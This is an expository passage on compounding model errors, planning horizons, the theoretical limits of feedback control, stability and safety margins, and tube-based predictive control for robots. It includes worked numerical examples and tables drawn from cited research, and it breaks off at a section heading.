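For a robot or vehicle, it is often more useful to measure error as a distance between the predicted and true states. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for this case. Let *ε* be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let *L* be the largest factor by which the real system can magnify a difference between two states in one step. The error after each step is then at most *ε* plus *L* times the previous error, so after *k* steps it is at most *ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*k*−1)). With a one-step error of 1 cm, the limits are:

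| *L* | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 12 m | 1.4 km |

When *L* is below 1, the system contracts, so differences between states shrink toward zero. A ball rolling in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so a model can predict its final position well even after many small errors. A pole balanced on its end is unstable, and a slight difference in its angle soon determines which way it falls. A moderately accurate model of a contracting system may be good enough for a plan of any length. For an unstable system, making the model ten times as accurate may extend the usable plan by only a few dozen steps, or about 24 when *L* = 1.1.

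Errors can also partly cancel when they point in opposite directions. If *L* is 1 and the one-step errors are random, independent and typically about 1 cm, the total after 100 steps is typically about 10 cm. If every error points the same way, the total is about 1 m. Errors build up this way when a robot navigates by dead reckoning with the wrong wheel diameter. They often do in learned models too, because a model that is wrong about a situation tends to be wrong in the same way each time.

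A developer can try to avoid compounding errors by training a model to predict many steps ahead directly. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this helps in linear systems. If the model sees the full state and the system is stable, repeating a one-step model gives the smallest error once there is plenty of data. A direct model needs separate parameters for each future step, and therefore more data. If the sensors are noisy or show only part of the state, the direct model can be much better.

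For example, suppose a tank's temperature drifts around a normal level, any deviation shrinks by 5% per step on average, and the thermometer's errors vary as much as the temperature does. A reading 10 degrees above normal then suggests a true deviation of 5 degrees, so the best forecast for ten steps ahead is 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3 degrees above normal. A one-step model that uses only the latest reading learns to multiply the measured deviation by 0.475 (half of 0.95). When applied ten times, the model predicts a deviation of only 0.006 degrees, because it halves its own prediction at every step as if that were another noisy reading. A model trained to predict ten steps ahead learns to multiply the measured deviation by about 0.3, which gives the correct forecast of 3 degrees.

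### What happens in learned models

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors grow in four kinds of learned world model. Each model trained on the same randomly collected data, received 10 real steps, and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. Many of the tasks were simple physical scenes, such as a rolling or spinning object, so that the true result was known exactly.

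One model, MoSim, learns equations for how the state changes over time. On a task with a rotating object, its average squared error was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.084 for the least accurate model. But its errors grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead, while those of the other three models grew less. Slower growth does not make those models safer for long plans. The researchers suspect that they gradually lose track of the particular situation and predict what usually happens instead. On the rotating-object task, the error eventually decreased, as one would expect of a contracting system, probably because the object came to rest.

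A model can also break down within a few steps. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained models of a simulated running robot and had them predict hundreds of steps. In an ordinary network, the predicted states became absurdly large after around 10 steps. The bound with *L* assumes that the one-step error stays below *ε* in every predicted state, but nothing ensures this once those states leave the range of the training data. The researchers then added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and so limits how far one prediction can move the state. This kept the predicted states within bounds, and the errors grew much more slowly.

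### Planning less far with a worse model

If errors grow with the horizon, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), using 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. They estimated a model of each environment from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions. The agent then followed the policy that was best under the model, an approach known as certainty equivalence. The researchers always evaluated the policy with a discount factor of 0.99, but let the agent plan with a lower one, which gave less weight to distant rewards.

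The best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. An agent planning with these values looks only about two or three steps ahead, although its score depended on about 100. The random environments probably exaggerate the effect. Each action leads to one of five states chosen at random, so the agent's present choice soon stops mattering, and the agent loses little by ignoring the distant future.

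Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting, or fitting accidental features of a small data set. If an agent cares only about the next reward, only one policy could be best, whatever the transition probabilities are. As the horizon grows, more policies could be best, eventually at least 256 in an environment of this size. The agent then has more chances to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. The paper's bound on the loss has one term for ignoring later rewards and another for model error. Lowering the planning discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 can add up to 90 to the first term, but it divides the second by at least 100.

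They found the same pattern in a search algorithm that samples possible futures from an accurate model. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Agents that train inside a learned model can use short rollouts, which are simulated sequences of a few steps. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a state the agent had really visited, so errors had little time to build up. They first calculated the best rollout length from a worst-case bound and got zero, which meant not using the model at all. They considered this too pessimistic, because when they measured the error of well-trained models, it increased less as the policy changed than the bound assumed. A revised bound that used the measured error allowed short rollouts.

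In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule began with 1-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on rollouts that long gave worse results, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the model tended to underestimate the agent's real reward, so the agent showed little sign of exploiting the model's errors. Short rollouts became common practice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained this way often use 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data once developers trust the model enough.

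More recent work suggests that long rollouts are sometimes better than short ones. A short rollout relies on a separate estimate of the rewards that come after it, and that estimate may be too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Ni and colleagues trained agents from fixed data sets without penalising uncertain predictions, and commonly used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. The agents averaged 80 on 12 robot-locomotion tasks, where 100 represents expert performance. With much shorter rollouts, the score fell to 22, mainly because the agents badly overestimated future rewards. Overestimation is probably less of a problem in the setting Janner and colleagues studied, where the agent keeps collecting real data that can correct it.

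The researchers trained 100 models on the same data and stopped each of these long rollouts when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) had already varied the planning horizon from state to state according to the estimated cumulative error. Varying the horizon makes more sense than setting a single limit, since a model may be reliable for hundreds of steps on flat ground but only a few when a robot's hand touches an object. Ni and colleagues' method still did much worse than the best alternative in a set of maze tasks, where the data covered few of the possible movements and the robot's contacts with the ground were hard to model.

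The best length also depends on the quality of the model. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps in a recent world model for robots, and the 50-step rollouts gave the best policies. But all these experiments measured average performance. A rollout can be accurate enough to improve a policy but too inaccurate to predict a failure probability to within 0.001.

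A shorter horizon can itself be dangerous, because the agent may not foresee a harm until it is too late to prevent it. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If it plans only one second ahead, it first predicts a collision with a stationary obstacle when the obstacle is 20 m away. Observing the road and replanning many times a second does not help, since each new plan also covers only one second. The car needs a horizon of at least two seconds at that speed. If its model is reliable for only one second, it can instead slow down to 10 m/s, so that its plan covers the 10 m it then needs to stop.

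## How much ignorance feedback can correct

An agent that observes the state after every action starts each prediction from the actual state, so its errors do not compound as they do in a long plan. In the earlier system that multiplies any deviation by 1.1 at each step, disturbances of 1 cm per step can grow to a deviation of 1.4 km over 100 steps. If the agent measures the deviation *x* at every step and applies a correction of −1.1*x*, it cancels everything except the latest disturbance and is never more than 1 cm off.

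Feedback can also correct for a badly wrong model. If the agent believes the factor is 1.5 instead of 1.1, it overcorrects, and each deviation leads to one 0.4 times as large in the opposite direction. Even with new disturbances at every step, the deviation stays below 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 cm. A fixed correction like this works as long as the model's factor is off by less than 1. An agent that also learns from its observations can cope with a worse model, and for some simple systems control theorists have worked out exactly how much worse the model can be.

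### One unknown function

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied systems of the form

*x*_{t+1} = *f*(*x*_t) + *u*_t + *w*_{t+1}

where the state *x* is a single number, *u* is the agent's action and *w* is a disturbance. The disturbance is bounded, but the agent does not know the bound. It does not know the function *f* either, except that *f* is not too steep: for any two states *x* and *y*, the values *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) differ by at most *L*|*x* − *y*| + *c*. The constant *c*, also unknown, allows *f* to have jumps. The agent may use any policy, including one that remembers everything it has observed.

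Xie and Guo proved that if the slope *L* is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), a single policy keeps the state and the actions bounded for every such function, starting state and disturbance. If *L* is at or above that value, every policy fails for some function.

The theorem also applies to agents that have a model. Yao (2026) explains in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* that the agent can choose its action to cancel the model's prediction, which leaves only the model's error. *L* then limits how steeply that error changes from one state to another. With *L* = 2, the error can differ by 2 m between states 1 m apart, and the agent can still keep the state bounded.

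A simple policy achieves this. After each step, the agent subtracts its action from the new state and stores the result, which is the value of *f* at the old state plus a disturbance. To choose the next action, it finds the visited state nearest to the current one and uses the value stored for that state as its estimate of *f*. It then subtracts this estimate from the midpoint of the range of states visited so far and takes the result as its action, which should bring the next state to that midpoint. Xie and Guo chose the midpoint because the estimates are only good close to states the agent has already visited.

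The table shows what happens if the true function is *f*(*x*) = *Lx* + 1, the state starts at 0 and there are no disturbances.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State if *L* = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 5.63 | 5.56 | 2.69 |
| State if *L* = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 9.25 | 21.9 | 48.8 | 105 |

While the state is rising, the nearest stored state is always the previous one, and the range runs from 0 to the present state. The next state is therefore

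*x*_{t+1} = *f*(*x*_t) − *f*(*x*_{t−1}) + *x*_t/2 = (*L* + ½)*x*_t − *L*·*x*_{t−1}

The agent misjudges *f* by *L* times the distance it has just moved, but aiming at the midpoint pulls the state back by half the range. With *L* = 2, this pull exceeds the error at step 5. From then on, every state the agent reaches lies between stored ones, and its estimates are accurate enough to keep the state within the range. With *L* = 3, the state more than doubles at every step. The growth reverses only if (*L* + ½)² is less than 4*L*, which for steep functions means that *L* is below 3/2 + √2.

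An agent that knows the function is a straight line can control it easily, since two observations reveal the slope. The agent here cannot rule out other functions, so Xie and Guo's impossibility proof can construct a bad one for any given policy. When the state is new, at a distance *d* from the nearest stored state, the next state could be anywhere in an interval about 2*Ld* wide. The action shifts this interval but cannot shrink it, so one end is always at least *Ld* from the midpoint of the range. If *f* takes the value at that end every time, and *L* is at or above the threshold, the state escapes.

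Yao proved that storing only six observations is enough for any slope below the threshold, provided that the agent discards those whose neighbours are close together compared with the range it has visited. In a simulated power converter, the method kept between two and six observations, while an earlier scheme at its finest resolution kept 171 to 190. The method's largest voltage error was comparable to that of two standard controllers.

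### Knowing the form of the function

An agent that knows the shape of *f* can handle functions that grow much faster than a straight line. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo's survey of this research, considers a function that grows like *θy*^*b*, where *y* is the state. The agent knows everything about the function, including the power *b*, except the coefficient *θ*.

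Suppose *b* is 3, disturbances are about 1 in size, the state is 10 and the agent's estimate of *θ* is off by 1. The agent misses its target of zero by 1 × 10³ = 1,000. From this miss it can calculate *θ* to within about 0.001, because the disturbance of 1 is small compared with 10³. But the state is now 1,000, so an error of 0.001 in *θ* causes a miss of 0.001 × 1,000³, or a million. The next misses are about a billion, a billion again, and then 1, because by then the agent knows *θ* precisely enough to offset the growth. If *b* is 4, the same calculation gives misses of 10⁴, 10¹², 10³² and 10⁸⁰, and they keep growing.

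The critical power is 4. Below 4, the agent can keep the system stable by acting as if its latest least-squares estimate of *θ* were correct, a method called certainty equivalence. At 4 or above, the state has some probability of growing faster than exponentially under any policy. Without the disturbance, a single observation would reveal *θ*, and the agent could control a function of any power.

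Feedback can control faster growth if the agent knows the power in advance. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, proves that the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.6, if the agent has to learn the power as well as the coefficient, but remains 4 if the agent has a finite list of candidate powers. An agent that knows the power is either 2.9 or 3.1 can therefore keep the state bounded, while one that knows only that the power lies between those values cannot guarantee this. The range is equally narrow in both cases, so the size of the parameter error does not explain the difference. More unknown coefficients also make the problem harder. According to Guo's survey, feedback cannot in general control growth of any power above 1 if the function is a sum of many powers with unknown coefficients.

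### Many dimensions

Most agents face states described by more than one number. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends Xie and Guo's theorem to states with *d* components, any of which can affect any other. There is again an exact threshold for the slope, and for large *d* it is

1 + (log *d*)/(2*d*)

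plus smaller terms, where log is the natural logarithm. The threshold never rises as dimensions are added. In two dimensions it is at least 1.4, at 100 dimensions it is below 1.141, and at 1,000 it is below 1.01975. At or above the threshold, every policy has some function for which the state escapes to infinity, even with no disturbances at all.

The baseline for these figures is 1, because when the slope is below 1 the system contracts and the state stays bounded even if the agent does nothing. Learning from feedback raises the tolerable slope above this baseline by 1.91 in one dimension, but by less than 0.02 in 1,000 dimensions.

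The reason is probably that old observations are less useful for predicting what happens in new states when there are more dimensions. On a line, a state between two stored ones is at most half the distance between them from the nearer one. In 1,000 dimensions, a thousand states can each lie 1 m from the centre along a different axis, and any two of them are then 1.41 m apart. A new state can therefore differ from the old ones in a direction the agent has not tried, where the function can push it slightly further out than before.

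An agent that knows nothing about the structure of a large world therefore cannot count on learning its dynamics quickly enough while acting. It must start with a model whose errors grow barely faster than the distance between states. Real agents are usually worse off than the agent in the theorem, which can push every component of the state directly and with unlimited force. But the threshold is set for the worst possible function, and few real environments behave like an opponent that chooses its response after seeing the agent's policy.

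Knowing how a system's components affect each other can offset much of the difficulty that extra dimensions add. If the agent knows that the components do not affect each other, it can control each one separately, and the limit for each is 2.91 again. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, found a similar limit for a network whose nodes do interact. Every node follows the same unknown function, and the controllers know how strongly each node influences the others. The limit on the slope is 2.91 divided by the largest total influence on any node, however many nodes there are. With 1,000 nodes, for example, the limit is 2.91 if the largest total is 1, and 1.46 if it is 2. The shared function helps because observing one node gives the controllers information about all the others.

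Symmetry also helps. If the agent knows that *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*), each observation at *x* also serves as one at −*x*, and the agent can aim for zero instead of the midpoint. In the one-dimensional problem, the rising sequence then follows *x*_{t+1} = *L*(*x*_t − *x*_{t−1}), which turns back for any *L* below 4.

The limit on the slope does not apply to linear systems. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) proves that a single policy can stabilise every system in a closed and bounded set of linear systems, provided that each could be stabilised by an agent that knew it. In general, the policy must have memory and be nonlinear, so it has to do something like learning.

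### Observing more often

The theorems so far measure time in steps, but designers of a physical system can choose how long a step lasts. Guo's survey covers a system that changes continuously at a rate *f*(*x*) + *u*. The agent observes the system every *h* seconds and holds its action constant between observations. It knows only that |*f*(*x*)| is at most *L*|*x*| + *c*, where *L* is now a rate per second.

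Whether a policy can keep the state bounded depends on the product *Lh*. If *Lh* is below log 4, or about 1.39, some policy keeps the state bounded for every such function. If it is above 7.53, no policy does. Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014), in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback*, report that later work lowered the upper threshold to about 4.76. Neither proof covers values between 1.39 and 4.76.

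For example, if *L* is 10 per second, observing every 0.13 seconds is enough, but every 0.5 seconds is too slow. If the unknown dynamics could be ten times as fast, the agent would have to observe every 0.013 seconds. An agent that halves the time between observations can tolerate twice the slope, so observing faster can make up for knowing less about the dynamics. This is one reason a balancing robot can work with a crude model of its own body if its control loop runs hundreds of times a second.

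*Stabilizability Theorems on Discrete-time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2020) notes that standard techniques can stabilise most nonlinear systems in continuous time, but their discrete-time counterparts may be impossible to control. Faster sampling does not always solve this problem. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that for some functions that grow faster than linearly, random disturbances make stabilisation impossible at any sampling rate, even if the agent knows the function exactly.

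### How much each observation must convey

Observations can also be too coarse. A linear system has modes, which are patterns of motion that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor |λ| per step. A mode with |λ| above 1 is unstable. According to the data-rate theorem, an agent that knows the system exactly can stabilise it only if it receives more than

Σ log₂|λ|

bits per step, where the sum covers the unstable modes. A system with modes of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits. The third mode adds nothing, because it dies out by itself.

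If a system has a single mode with λ = 2 and the agent knows that the state is within a distance *C* of zero, this uncertainty doubles at each step. One bit of feedback per step tells the agent which half of the range the state is in, which halves the uncertainty again, so without disturbances it stays at *C*. With disturbances of up to 1 cm per step, the uncertainty grows by 1 cm per step without limit. Two bits per step let the agent divide the range into four, so one step takes the uncertainty from *C* to *C*/2 + 1 cm, and over many steps it settles at 2 cm.

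*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that the number of different messages the sensor needs is λ rounded down, plus one. That is three messages for λ = 2 and two for any λ below 2. When λ is below 2 and disturbances are bounded, the sensor only has to report whether the state is positive or negative. The agent then pushes the state back by λ*C*/2, where *C* is the current limit on the state's distance from zero. With disturbances of up to 1 cm, the state ends up within 1/(1 − λ/2) cm of zero, which is 4 cm for λ = 1.5, 20 cm for λ = 1.9 and 2 m for λ = 1.99. When disturbances are occasionally very large, the sensor can use some of its messages to report whether the state is still within the expected range, and the agent widens the range if it is not.

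The theorem requires an agent that knows λ. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, ask what happens if λ could be anywhere within *ε* of an estimated value λ*. For a system with one mode, with λ* − *ε* above 1, the agent needs more than

log₂[2 log(1 − *ε*) / log((λ* − *ε*)/(λ* + *ε*))]

bits per step, before rounding up to a whole number of bits. With λ* = 2, this gives:

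| Possible values of λ | Bits needed if λ is known to be the highest of these | Bits needed if λ is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 exactly | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 1.01 to 2.99 | 1.58 | 3.09 |

The agent must do more than design for the most unstable possibility, because it also doesn't know exactly how far its correction will move the state. Parameter error has the largest effect when the state is far from zero, because the error is multiplied by the state. The best sensor therefore divides the outer part of the range more finely than the middle.

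As *ε* approaches 1, the required rate grows without bound. Even with a perfect observation of a state at distance *C*, the agent can predict the next state only to within *εC*, so if *ε* is 1 or more, its uncertainty never shrinks. Like the fixed correction at the start of the section, Okano and Ishii's agent has this limit because it never narrows its range for λ. Keeping the full range is reasonable if λ can change from step to step. But if λ is constant and the agent observes the state accurately, it can learn λ and overcome the limit, as the result for unknown linear systems shows.

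### Bounded states and safety constraints

All these theorems concern whether the state stays bounded, and the bound can be enormous. If the slope in the straight-line example is 2.9, just below the threshold, the nearest-neighbour policy eventually brings the state back. But the state starts at 0, moves to 1, and climbs for 52 steps to about 900 billion before it turns around. Long before then, the policy would require more force than any motor or brake can supply.

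A safety constraint is much stricter. Suppose the states in the example with *L* = 2 are distances in metres, and there is a wall at 5 m. The policy satisfies the theorem but still hits the wall at step 4. If a better model let the agent cancel most of the function, leaving an error with a slope of 0.4 instead of 2, the state would never pass 1.7 m, even if the agent learned nothing along the way.

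Feedback corrects an error only after the error has had an effect. This is harmless when a thermostat lets a room cool by half a degree, but feedback cannot undo a fatal collision. When the first mistake could cause irreversible harm, the agent's model and safety margin have to be good enough before it acts.

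## How large a safety margin should be

Engineers use the word "margin" for two things. A stability margin is how far the real system can differ from the model before feedback control fails. A safety margin is the physical room between the planned behaviour and the constraint, such as the distance a robot keeps from a wall. A large margin of one kind does not guarantee the other. If a robot's controller overcorrects so that each swing is larger than the last, the robot eventually hits the wall however far away it started. A stable robot that plans to pass 1 cm from the wall will hit it if the model is wrong by 2 cm.

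### How much error a feedback loop tolerates

In a feedback loop, a model error affects the output, the controller reacts to the change, and its reaction passes through the same error again. If the effect is smaller each time it comes round, it dies out. The small-gain condition therefore guarantees stability if, at every frequency of oscillation,

size of the model error × sensitivity of the loop to that error < 1

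Suppose the controller and the modelled system together multiply a signal by *L*, a complex number that depends on the frequency. If the model's error is measured as a fraction of the modelled response, the loop's sensitivity to that error is |*L*/(1 + *L*)|. If the sensitivity times the largest permitted error exceeds 1 at any frequency, at least one error within that limit makes the loop unstable.

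NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a lecture for engineers, analyses a system whose model is accurate to within 10% for slow signals but much less accurate for fast ones. At 32 cycles per second, the error can be 9.9 times the modelled response. The control loop is guaranteed to be stable if the error limit multiplied by the controller's sensitivity is below 1 at every frequency. With a slow controller, this product never exceeds 0.3, so the loop would stay stable even if the errors were 3.3 times as large as assumed. A controller five times as fast reacts more to fast signals. At 32 cycles per second its sensitivity is 0.14, which gives a product of 1.42. The lecture constructs an error that makes this loop oscillate forever, even though the error is only 70% as large as the assumed limit.

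Both controllers work well in the model. Their phase margins, which measure how much extra lag a loop tolerates, are 91° and 76°, well above the 45° or so that engineers commonly ask for. The faster controller fails on the actual system because it relies on the model at frequencies where the model is poor. An agent therefore needs a model that is accurate about fast behaviour if it is to react quickly, and must respond more slowly without one.

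Testing one error at a time can also be misleading. NASA's lecture describes a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. If only one channel is stronger than the model predicts, the loop stays stable however large the difference. But if one channel is 10% stronger than predicted and the other 10% weaker, the satellite becomes unstable. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) criticises military flight-control rules that had engineers vary one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. When an aircraft changes speed or altitude, the effect of all its control surfaces changes at once.

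### Optimal control with no stability margin

An agent that chooses the best possible actions can also have a good stability margin. One example is the linear-quadratic regulator, which observes the full state of a linear system and minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that it stays stable if each action has at least half its modelled strength, even if the strength of several actions changes at once. With several actions, this guarantee requires a cost function that penalises each one separately. Otherwise, the margin can be arbitrarily small.

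A system with one state shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a deviation *x* grows at a rate of *x* per second, and the agent counters it with a correction of −*kx*. Any *k* above 1 makes the deviation shrink. The optimal *k* is 1 + √(1 + *q*), where *q* is the penalty on deviations relative to effort. This is always at least 2, so the agent pushes at least twice as hard as it needs to, and its motor can lose up to half its strength before control fails.

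The guarantee covers the strength of the actions but not their timing. The loop tolerates a delay of up to 0.6 seconds with *k* = 2, but only 1.6 milliseconds with *k* = 1,000. The guarantee also does not cover actions that fall below half strength, for example because an actuator has reached its limit. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that their line of research began with a depth controller for the Trident submarine, which became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit.

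Most agents have to estimate part of the state from noisy sensors. The Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement, is the optimal estimator for a linear system with normally distributed noise. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an optimal regulator loses every general guarantee of a stability margin when it relies on this estimator.

His counterexample has two states. The first, *x*₁, changes at a rate of *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the second, *x*₂, at a rate of *x*₂ + *u*, where *u* is the agent's action. A random disturbance pushes both states equally, and a noisy sensor measures only *x*₁. The optimal agent minimizes the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*² over time. It sets *u* to −*f* times its estimate of *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The optimal estimator corrects its estimates of both states by *d* times the difference between the measured and predicted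 *x*₁, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*) and *σ* is the intensity of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise.

Now suppose the real actuator is *m* times as strong as the model assumes. One of the conditions for stability is

(*m* − 1) × *d* × *f* < 1

This again has the small-gain form, with *m* − 1 as the error and *df* as the sensitivity. With *q* = *σ* = 1, both *d* and *f* are 4.24, so an actuator just 5.6% too strong makes the system unstable. Under the other conditions, an actuator 8% too weak also makes it unstable. If the agent could observe both states and used the same *f*, the system would be stable at any actuator strength above 47% of nominal.

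| *q* and *σ* | Increase in strength that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The tolerance never exceeds 6.25% for positive values of *q* and *σ*, because *d* and *f* are always above 4. A higher penalty on deviations makes the agent act more strongly, and a larger disturbance makes the estimator react more strongly to its sensor. Both reactions are optimal if the model is exact. The cost function doesn't reward tolerance of a wrong *m*, because *m* is always 1 in the model.

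Engineers can restore most of the margin by deliberately giving the estimator false figures for the disturbance. If they design it for an enormous disturbance that enters only through the actuator, the loop with *q* = 1 again tolerates an actuator with anything from about half to more than a hundred times its modelled strength. The estimates are then no longer optimal for the actual disturbance. An agent that is optimal in its model may have no tolerance for model error, so its designers have to check the tolerance separately.

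### How much room to leave

A stable agent still departs from its plan whenever its model is wrong, so it also needs a safety margin. Tube-based predictive control provides a way to calculate how large that margin should be. In ordinary model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. In the tube-based version in Raković and Mayne's *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (2005), the agent plans as if the model were exact, while a second controller steers the real system back towards the plan.

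Let *e* be the distance between the real state and the planned one. If the second controller shrinks this distance to a fraction *ρ* at each step, and the model's error adds at most *w̄*, then

*e*_{t+1} ≤ *ρe*_t + *w̄*

Prediction errors build up in the same way over a long plan, with *L* in place of *ρ*. Because *ρ* is below 1, the deviation never exceeds *w̄*(1 + *ρ* + *ρ*² + …), which equals *w̄*/(1 − *ρ*). The real path therefore stays inside a tube of this radius around the plan, and if the plan keeps at least this far from the constraint, the agent never violates it. For a one-step error of at most 0.1 m, the required margins are:

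| Effect on deviations per step | Margin |
|---|---|
| Feedback halves them (*ρ* = 0.5) | 0.2 m |
| Feedback shrinks them by 20% (*ρ* = 0.8) | 0.5 m |
| Feedback shrinks them by 5% (*ρ* = 0.95) | 2 m |
| No feedback, and they grow by 20% | 2.6 m after 10 steps, 19 m after 20 |

Lowering *ρ* from 0.95 to 0.8 through better feedback reduces the margin as much as making the model four times as accurate, and may well be easier.

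Corrections also use some of the agent's available control. In Raković and Mayne's numerical example, the disturbance can change each of two states by up to 0.5 per step, and the states must stay below 1.85 and 2. Their figures imply that the tube extends 0.925 and 1 from the plan, so the margin takes up half the room for each state. Corrections can use up to 0.88 of the 2.4 units of control, which leaves 1.52 for the planner.

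The margin can be smaller at the start of a plan, because the agent has just observed the state and deviations have not yet built up. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use a tube that widens this way for a small balancing robot with *ρ* = 0.815. The margin after five steps is 3.5 times the margin after one, and it levels off at 5.4 times. Replanning resets the tube to zero width.

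So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly where it is. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) adds a separate allowance for errors in the estimated state. If the robot needs a margin of 0.5 m for deviations from its plan, and its position estimate can be off by 0.1 m, the plan has to stay 0.6 m away from obstacles.

### Errors that grow with speed and effort

A fixed *w̄* has to cover the worst error in any situation, even if most errors are much smaller. In a robot arm, for example, a wrong figure for the mass of a link matters more the harder the arm accelerates. Wullt, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators*, limit the one-step error to

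*a* × acceleration + *b* × speed + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on how uncertain the arm's parameters are. The planner can then narrow the tube by planning a slower or smoother movement.

Speed-dependent errors also weaken the feedback. When the arm is off its plan, its speed and acceleration differ from those planned, which can increase the model's error. This adds *L*_β to *ρ*, so deviations shrink only to a fraction *ρ* + *L*_β of their size at each step. Suppose *ρ* is 0.8, *L*_β is 0.1, and the one-step error is 2 cm at rest plus 4 cm for each m/s of planned speed. The margin is 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 m at rest and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 m at a steady 2 m/s. With a fixed margin, the arm would have to keep 1 m away from everything, but with a variable one it can slow down and pass through a narrow gap.

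If *L*_β rises to 0.2, the sum reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite margin. In the worst case, the model's error then cancels all of the feedback's corrective effect, leaving the loop with no stability margin, and extra room cannot make up for that. Extra room can make up for dynamics missing from the model, but only up to a point. Falugi and Mayne, in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, treat these missing dynamics as an additional disturbance and require the agent to keep its output within a limit so that the disturbance stays bounded.

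Wullt and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a six-jointed industrial arm that moved an object from a bin to a shelf. Their method tolerated larger errors in the arm's mass and damping than a fixed tube did, and it allowed faster movement. A planner with the same wrong model and no margin never reached the shelf, because at some point it could not find a plan that satisfied the constraints.

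### The same correction for barrier functions

Many safety filters, which replace an agent's proposed action if they predict that it leads to a violation, use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as the distance to a wall. At each step, the filter allows only actions for which

predicted next *h* ≥ (1 − *α*) × present *h*

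With *α* = 0.05, a robot 1 m from the wall may move 5 cm closer in one step, and a robot 10 cm away may move only half a centimetre closer. If the model is exact, the robot never reaches the wall.

Suppose *h* is a distance and the real value after each step can be up to *w̄* lower than predicted. The robot can cross the edge of the safe set, but the condition requires it to recover a fraction *α* of any overshoot at every step. At an overshoot of *w̄*/*α*, the recovery equals the largest possible error, so the robot never goes further. Control theorists call this input-to-state safety, meaning that errors can push the agent out of the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on their size.

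Designers can keep the robot out of the wall by moving the edge of the safe set inwards by *w̄*/*α*. This is the tube formula with *ρ* = 1 − *α*, so an error of 0.1 m again requires a margin of 0.5 m for *α* = 0.2 and 2 m for *α* = 0.05. They can instead raise the required value of the predicted *h* by *w̄* at every step, which makes the barrier function robust to that error. The robot can then hold its position only if it is at least *w̄*/*α* from the wall, so it needs the same amount of room. If *h* is not a distance, the designers have to multiply *w̄* by the steepest rate at which *h* changes with the state.

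A larger *α* requires less room but allows the robot to approach the wall faster, so it has to brake harder at the end. If its brakes are too weak, there may be no action that meets the filter's condition.

### When a wider margin causes more violations

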